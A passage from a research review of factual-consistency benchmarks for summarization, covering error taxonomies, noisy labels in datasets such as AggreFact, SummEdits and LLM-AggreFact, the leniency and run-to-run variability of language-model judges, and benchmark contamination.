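Part of the difference in recall may also come from the labels, which use one name for two kinds of error. About 90 percent of the CNN/DM summaries in this comparison come from older systems, and nearly all of those must be from FRANK, because the only other possible source, Goyal'21, has just 25 CNN/DM test summaries. A footnote says that the comparison excludes FRANK, but this can only be true for XSum, where most of the labels come from XSumFaith. An "extrinsic noun phrase" on CNN/DM is therefore usually a FRANK entity error, which may well be intrinsic, while on XSum it is usually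 an addition that XSumFaith's annotators marked.

### A shared set of error types

Tang and colleagues recommend that new datasets use their taxonomy, or at least definitions from earlier work. Three later papers suggest that this has not happened consistently:

- *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), on dialogue summaries, still finds detailed error schemes "largely unstandardized". It also finds that their categories overlap, and it proposes a new hierarchy with mutually exclusive types.
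- *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts FRANK's types to check summaries against the passages cited as evidence for them. Its "grammatical error" is a garbled passage, whereas FRANK's is a garbled summary.
- *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) asks ChatGPT to name errors as intrinsic, extrinsic, noun, predicate or quantifier. A wrong number could be intrinsic, noun and quantifier at once.

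Reusing familiar names for error types is not enough to make results from two datasets comparable. Researchers would also need to label some of the same summaries under both schemes, as happened by accident with FRANK and XSumFaith.

### Smaller units

Tang and colleagues found word-level marks easier to convert than FRANK's sentence labels. Such marks also allow new kinds of tests. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses them to create about 213,000 unfinished sentences to test whether a detector flags an error as soon as it appears.

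Smaller units might also make annotators more careful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of its sentences are right, even though one unsupported sentence should make it inconsistent. They had five language models score each sentence separately. The annotators' labels should match the lowest sentence score best if they followed the strict rule, and the average score best if they went by an overall impression.

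The average matched better for all five models on two of four benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. One, HaluEval, labels news highlights as faithful without anyone checking them, so its labels aren't evidence of how annotators behave. The other consists mostly of answers to questions, and in a sample of 25 of its texts, annotators almost always judged a text's sentences all correct or all incorrect.

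On AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries by newer systems, the average did better for three of the five models, by 0.02 or less. The method also requires the models to misjudge fewer than 17.5 percent of sentences. Their estimated error rates were 12 to 16 percent, but all five confidence intervals extend above 17.5 percent. The paper's text describes the intervals as staying below that limit.

The manual check is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 13 sentences that all five models had rejected, taken from CNN/DM summaries that people had labelled consistent. Ten of the sentences were unsupported. One said that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said that their manager was six games from winning the title. But only 2 percent of the summaries labelled consistent had a sentence that all five models rejected, so the check uncovered few wrong labels.

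People who judge whole sentences can also miss errors. In two other datasets, Zhang and colleagues divided sentences into about five claims each. They reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but that contained a claim all five models rejected, and found a real error in nine, such as a wrong number for a city resolution. The other 11 rejections were unconfirmed, so checking smaller claims also produces more false alarms.

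Labeling smaller units of a summary doesn't settle whether adding true information that isn't in the source counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in question answering.

### Recording disagreement

*TRUE* could recount XSumFaith's errors only because the released file keeps each annotator's marks. Keeping the separate judgements takes no extra work once annotators have made them, so it is the easiest of these remedies to adopt.

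Some cases are unclear no matter how many people judge them. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used language models to find suspicious labels among 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, then reviewed 344 of those labels by hand. They judged 117 labels wrong and 159 claims ambiguous, or 6.7 and 9.1 percent of all 1,749 claims. Since they reviewed only claims that the models had flagged, the true numbers could be higher.

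The labels for AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries changed the most. The sample had 47 claims labelled supported and 47 labelled unsupported. After the review, 62 were labelled supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous, which adds up to 95 claims, one more than the original sample. At most 21 of the 47 claims first labelled unsupported kept that label. On XSum, the number of unsupported claims only fell from 50 to 49.

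In one ambiguous CNN/DM example, the article says "United" and the claim says "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A football fan would accept the claim, but other annotators might not.

Correcting labels and removing ambiguous claims also changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. On the ambiguous claims alone, it had the highest macro-F1, but only 30.9, while OpenAI's larger o1 model scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks resolve such cases differently. The scores are also low partly because the team found these claims by looking for labels that language models disputed.

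Removing ambiguous claims makes a test cleaner, but detectors still have to handle them in use. Ding and colleagues kept them, using the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that need outside knowledge and "Ambiguous" for sentences whose label depends on how one reads them. In one summary, a factory moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. The annotators recorded the label for each reading.

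About a tenth of the items in each study were unclear, but for different reasons. Outside knowledge accounts for a fifth of the ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues found and nearly all of the unclear sentences in Ding and colleagues' data. The studies used different texts, but they also defined unclear cases differently, so labels for these cases need a common standard as much as error types do.

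All the general language models that Ding and colleagues tested missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, although GPT-5, with access to the web pages that the annotators had used, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6 percent on the clear ones. The models usually classified Out-Dependent sentences as supported by the document. A benchmark that forbids outside knowledge would count this as a mistake, but one that accepts true additions would not.

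## Language models as judges, and the benchmarks built to test them

Researchers began using general language models to judge consistency within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Luo and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests, using the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on all six SummaC datasets.

### ChatGPT on the SummaC datasets in 2023

Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the article and the summary, and told it that a summary is consistent if the article supports all its information. In one prompt they asked only for a yes or no, and in another they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They counted replies such as "mostly consistent" as inconsistent. They also tried adding solved examples to the prompt but gave up, because the results changed with the examples' number and order.

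| Dataset | ChatGPT, yes or no | ChatGPT, reasoning first | Best earlier metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.3 | 74.3 | 70.4 (SummaC-ZS) |
| XSumFaith | 64.7 | 63.1 | 66.4 (SummaC-Conv) |
| Polytope, original labels | 56.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 (QuestEval) |
| FactCC | 74.7 | 79.5 | 89.5 (SummaC-Conv) |
| SummEval | 76.5 | 83.3 | 81.7 (SummaC-Conv) |
| FRANK | 80.9 | 82.6 | 82.1 (QuestEval) |
| Average | 69.5 | 74.0 | 74.4 (SummaC-Conv) |

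Prompting ChatGPT to reason helped it nearly match SummaC-Conv's average balanced accuracy without using validation labels to set a threshold. On AggreFact, however, a similar prompt lowered ChatGPT's score in all six groups of summaries.

ChatGPT was too lenient. With the reasoning prompt, it recognized more than 95 percent of the consistent summaries in every dataset except XSumFaith. Its balanced accuracies imply that it detected at most 72 percent of the inconsistent summaries in SummEval, 70 percent in FRANK, 64 percent in FactCC and 28 percent in Polytope. The Polytope figure is not a concern, because most of the summaries counted as inconsistent there don't misreport the article. For the other datasets, Luo and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT relied on how similar a summary's wording was to the article's, which would also explain why it rejected more of the heavily reworded XSum summaries.

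Some of ChatGPT's mistakes are debatable. One article reports that the lower house of Italy's parliament gave final approval to a bill by 334 votes to 61. The summary says that prime minister Matteo Renzi won the latest stage of a vote in parliament, and ChatGPT judged it consistent with the article. Luo and colleagues call this false reasoning because Italian bills need the approval of both houses, but the article seems to support the summary.

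When asked for a rating from 1 to 10, ChatGPT gave a 1 to a summary that all three SummEval experts had given full marks for consistency. It cited missing details, so it was mistakenly judging coverage instead of consistency.

### The same datasets in 2025

In October 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open models on SummaC. They ran each model three times with the same prompt to see whether it would repeat its answers. Language models normally choose each word partly at random (sampling), so a model used as a judge can accept a summary in one run and reject it in the next.

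| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The DeepSeek entry is a smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so its score doesn't measure what the full model can do. Qwen 3 scored five points higher than ChatGPT had in 2023, while Llama 3.1 scored well below it. Newer models don't always score higher. In 2026, Bai and colleagues measured 76.5 percent for GPT-5 on FRANK, six points below ChatGPT's 2023 result, though they used a different prompt and perhaps different summaries.

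Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. With two labels, chance disagreement can't exceed about 50 percent, so an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs of Qwen 3 disagreed on at most 11 percent of summaries, or about 550 of the 5,212 test items. For Llama 3.1, the limit is 34 percent. Qwen 3's overall score barely moved between runs because changes in both directions mostly cancelled out, so a stable score doesn't mean that the verdict on a particular summary is stable.

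Turning sampling off makes a judge give the same answer each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts performance, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The gains from a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, are more convincing. Repeatability doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that always answered "consistent" would be perfectly repeatable.

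The SummaC data has only one label per summary, so it can't be used to measure how often human annotators would change their own labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend asking annotators to judge some items twice.

### SummEdits: many small edits to a verified summary

By 2023, unreliable labels had become a bigger obstacle than a lack of data. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, which Philippe Laban led after SummaC, found that at least 6 percent of AggreFact's labels on newer summaries were wrong, and introduced the SummEdits benchmark in response.

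The team also objected to five-point ratings. On dialogue summaries that people had rated this way, GPT-4 accepted 2 percent of those near the bottom of the scale and 88 percent of those at the top. It accepted about half of those rated around 4, where a yes-or-no label is close to arbitrary.

A model can also give the correct yes-or-no answer for a wrong reason. Annotators read more than 3,600 explanations that 16 language models gave for calling summaries inconsistent. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time. ChatGPT was better than Claude at the yes-or-no task but gave roughly half as many correct explanations.

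SummEdits avoids having a person read a whole document for every label:

1. An annotator reads a document and a "seed" summary of it, and discards the pair if the summary has any factual error or awkward writing. About 58 percent of the seeds passed.
2. ChatGPT writes around 30 slightly edited versions of each seed.
3. The same annotator labels each version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The borderline ones, about 6 percent, are dropped.

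In one seed summary, European Commission staff must delete TikTok from their work devices. Replacing "delete" with "remove" keeps the summary consistent, but changing it so that staff are "not required" to delete the app makes it inconsistent. An annotator who already knows the document can judge such changes quickly.

The benchmark covers ten kinds of text. The last three columns give balanced accuracy in 2023.

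| Domain | Items | Consistent (%) | QAFactEval | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 819 | 39.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Podcasts | 500 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 90.8 |
| US bills | 853 | 42.3 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 87.5 |
| Chat messages | 664 | 36.4 | 66.3 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| Shakespeare scenes | 814 | 46.4 | 61.9 | 84.6 | 96.9 |
| Research abstracts | 466 | 31.1 | 67.5 | 82.4 | 89.3 |
| Meetings | 431 | 42.5 | 62.4 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
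| Earnings calls | 668 | 38.0 | 72.9 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| Sales emails | 613 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.1 | 87.4 |
| Sales calls | 520 | 33.3 | 68.5 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Overall | 6,348 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 82.4 | 90.9 |

QAFactEval did best on news, the only kind of text in the older datasets. GPT-4's overall score rose to 88.9 when it also saw the seed summary and only had to judge the change, so most of its difficulty lay in finding the relevant facts in the document. GPT-4 detected added negations best (92.7) and swapped opposites worst (81.3). Summaries with several types of error were easier to detect than those with one.

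Annotators agreed on the three labels with a kappa of 0.82, which rose to 0.92 after the team removed every item that anyone had labelled borderline. The higher figure is accurate for the final benchmark, but it is partly due to leaving out the hard cases. The annotation took about 150 hours and cost around $3,000, or $300 per domain. The team estimates that labelling one domain with FRANK's method would cost $6,000.

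However, ChatGPT wrote all the edits, which might favour similar models, and the errors were introduced deliberately rather than made by a summarizer by accident. Each domain had around 40 documents before filtering, so the 6,348 items probably come from fewer than 250 seeds and are far from independent tests.

Even so, SummEdits separated detectors that AggreFact could not. The team also tested them on 150 of FactCC's artificial examples:

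| Detector | FactCC, artificial examples | AggreFact, newer summarizers | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-based metric | 67.2 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| SummaC | 96.8 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 73.9 | 65.7 |
| ChatGPT | 84.3 | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 82.4 |

The five scores fall within six points of each other on AggreFact, where the parse-based metric ranks first, but span 27 points on SummEdits, where it ranks last. SummEdits' cleaner labels and wider range of texts probably each explain part of these differences.

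### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, released with *MiniCheck* in April 2024, broadened the task from summaries to any claim with a source document. It began with ten datasets, and its makers later added RAGTruth.

LLM-AggreFact keeps only those summaries from the older collections that were generated by AggreFact's newest group of systems, such as BART and PEGASUS. It therefore excludes FactCC, XSumFaith and CoGenSumm, and includes only part of SummEval, FRANK and Polytope. Language models or search engines generated most of the other claims. The exception is WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia.

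The table gives the number of test claims and the balanced accuracy of three systems. *HalluGuard* reported the Qwen 3 scores in October 2025, and Hobbs and Hinson collected the other scores in November 2026. GauntletScore is Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial checker.

| Dataset | Text to check | Claims | Supported (%) | Qwen 3 32B | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 89.8 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
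| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 558 | 51.1 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| TofuEval, MediaSum | Interview summaries | 726 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| TofuEval, MeetingBank | Meeting summaries | 772 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 31.0 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| REVEAL | Answers to questions | 1,710 | 23.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ClaimVerify | Search engine answers | 1,088 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
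| FactCheck-GPT | Language model answers | 1,566 | 24.0 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | Long answers | 1,911 | 58.7 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | Text based on retrieved documents | 16,371 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Average | | 29,320 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

The overall score is the unweighted mean across datasets, as in SummaC, so AggreFact-CNN counts as much as RAGTruth. But AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the overall score by 0.08 points, which is more than the 0.06-point gap between GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max.

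The top five systems on the public leaderboard in November 2026 were all "decision models", which answer a question with probabilities instead of writing text. They scored between 78.5 and 79.5, only one or two points above a general open model from 2025. Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed general frontier model on about a tenth of the claims, which scored 79.6, statistically tied with their checker's 80.0 on the same claims.

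LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares systems without tuning a threshold for each dataset. It recommends exploring such tuning in practice because it can raise scores slightly, although frontier models benefit little. It also says that experts produced all the labels, but crowd workers labelled the FRANK summaries.

Models are still lenient when judging news summaries, as they were in 2023. Two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson use as components accepted 97 and 98 percent of the supported CNN/DM summaries but caught only 37 and 33 percent of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore caught 58 percent. It correctly judged 15 summaries that one of these models misjudged, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time.

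FaithBench, which Bao, Li and colleagues released in 2024, uses none of the older summaries. Ten language models wrote its summaries, and human experts labelled those on which well-known detectors disagreed. The best detectors scored close to 50 percent. Choosing cases where detectors disagree guarantees that many of them will be wrong, so these scores don't show that the detectors were guessing on ordinary summaries. The scores also aren't comparable with those on a benchmark that samples summaries at random.

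### Long documents

Even in LLM-AggreFact, only 12 percent of claims come with a document of 800 words or more. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers.

GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that should not affect its consistency. It paraphrased the summary, simplified it, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, shortened it, turned statements into equivalent negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should give each rewrite about the same score as the original summary.

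Many of the metrics can't process a whole judgment at once, so Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, plus the sentences around them. As in SummaC-ZS, they kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these to score the summary.

MiniCheck's scores changed least, but equivalent negations lowered them, especially on the legal texts. UniEval, which treats evaluation as answering questions, had trouble with negations in all three domains. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened legal summaries.

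None of the rewrites deliberately introduces an error, so this test doesn't show whether a detector can catch one. A metric that gave every summary the same score would pass perfectly. SummEdits is more demanding in this respect because it mixes harmless edits with harmful ones.

The effect of adding neighbouring sentences is also hard to interpret. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no neighbours to 0.64 with two on each side, while SummaC-Conv's rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. A longer passage could raise the scores of false sentences too, and Mujahid and colleagues, who treat higher scores as an improvement, had no human labels to check this. AlignScore's rise does show that a threshold chosen for one passage length may fail at another.

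In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries of documents up to 27,000 words long. The judges matched the ratings much better than word-overlap measures did, especially on writing quality. For factual accuracy, however, the researchers asked the judges whether the summary contains "the same information as the original document". That wording could lead a judge to mark down omissions, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

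### Can the old labels still rank strong judges?

Wrong labels don't necessarily put judges in the wrong order. Suppose a share *a* of the "consistent" labels and a share *b* of the "inconsistent" labels are wrong, and a judge does equally well on mislabelled and correctly labelled summaries of the same kind. Then, with balanced accuracy in percent,

measured − 50 = (1 − a − b) · (true − 50)

Every judge's distance from 50 shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

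Label errors shrink the gaps between scores, which makes the smaller gaps harder to tell from chance. In the review by Seo and colleagues, at least 15 of the 47 "unsupported" labels from AggreFact-CNN were wrong, so *b*, the share of those labels that are wrong, is at least 0.32. Even with no errors among the other labels, a true lead of ten points would shrink to less than seven. GauntletScore's 95 percent interval on this dataset runs from 69.8 to 83.0, or nearly seven points either way.

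A perfect judge would score at most about 84 on AggreFact-CNN with these labels, and about 72 if it also accepted the claims that Seo and colleagues found ambiguous. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they may help explain why scores on this dataset have hardly changed. The best model in *MiniCheck* scored 69.9 in 2024, and the six systems with the highest overall averages before GauntletScore scored 63.9 to 67.8 in November 2026.

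The SummaC datasets have a similar ceiling. A perfect judge would score about 57 on Polytope's original labels, and one that matched FRANK's labels would score about 68 on XSumFaith. Even if the labels in the other four datasets were flawless, such a judge would average about 87 across all six. Qwen 3's score of 80 is therefore only about 7 points below the ceiling.

There is also evidence that the uncorrected labels can still rank models whose performance differs more widely. The corrections by Seo and colleagues moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth, but the eight general language models in their ranking stayed in the same order relative to each other. The gaps between those models did change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's o1 shrank from 3.3 points of macro-F1 to 0.6.

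MiniCheck may have fallen because the old labels overstated its accuracy, but the review may also have favoured general language models. People rechecked only the labels that at least one of four such models had disputed. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but similar models may make the same judgements. The disputed cases were also hard for people to judge, and two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of them.

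Judges can also differ in how well they follow a dataset's conventions. Adding nine solved examples to the prompt improved the scores of 11 of 12 language models. Seo and colleagues suspect that instructions alone can't cover all the special cases. If so, part of the difference between two judges' scores may come from how well their prompts match the annotators' rules.

The old labels can therefore distinguish a weak judge from a strong one, but they can't reliably rank judges whose scores are a point or two apart.

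### Exposure in training data

The labels of these benchmarks are public, so a language model may have seen them during training. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they can't rule this out for the models in their checker or for any other system on the leaderboard.

Judging by the scores, memorization seems not to have had a large effect. A model that had memorized AggreFact-CNN's labels, including the wrong ones, should score far above 70. But a one-point benefit would be hard to notice and could still change the order of the leaderboard.

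Researchers can use wrong labels to check for exposure to a benchmark, because a judge that agrees with them unusually often may have learned them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels in language-model benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. Land then looked for models that agreed with the flagged labels more than expected. Such agreement could come from contamination or from tuning a model too closely to the benchmark. Researchers could run the same check on AggreFact, where two teams have already identified many of the wrong labels.

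Using new material helps only for a while. SummEdits used news from February 2023 and podcast transcripts from an unreleased test set, but the finished benchmark was then published with its labels.

A test stays useful longer if part of it is kept private. Google DeepMind (2024) published 860 examples of FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models' answers stay within a supplied document, and kept the other 859 private. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also keeps some of its prompts private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, runs all the evaluations. These benchmarks test models as writers, but the same arrangement would work for benchmarks that test them as judges.
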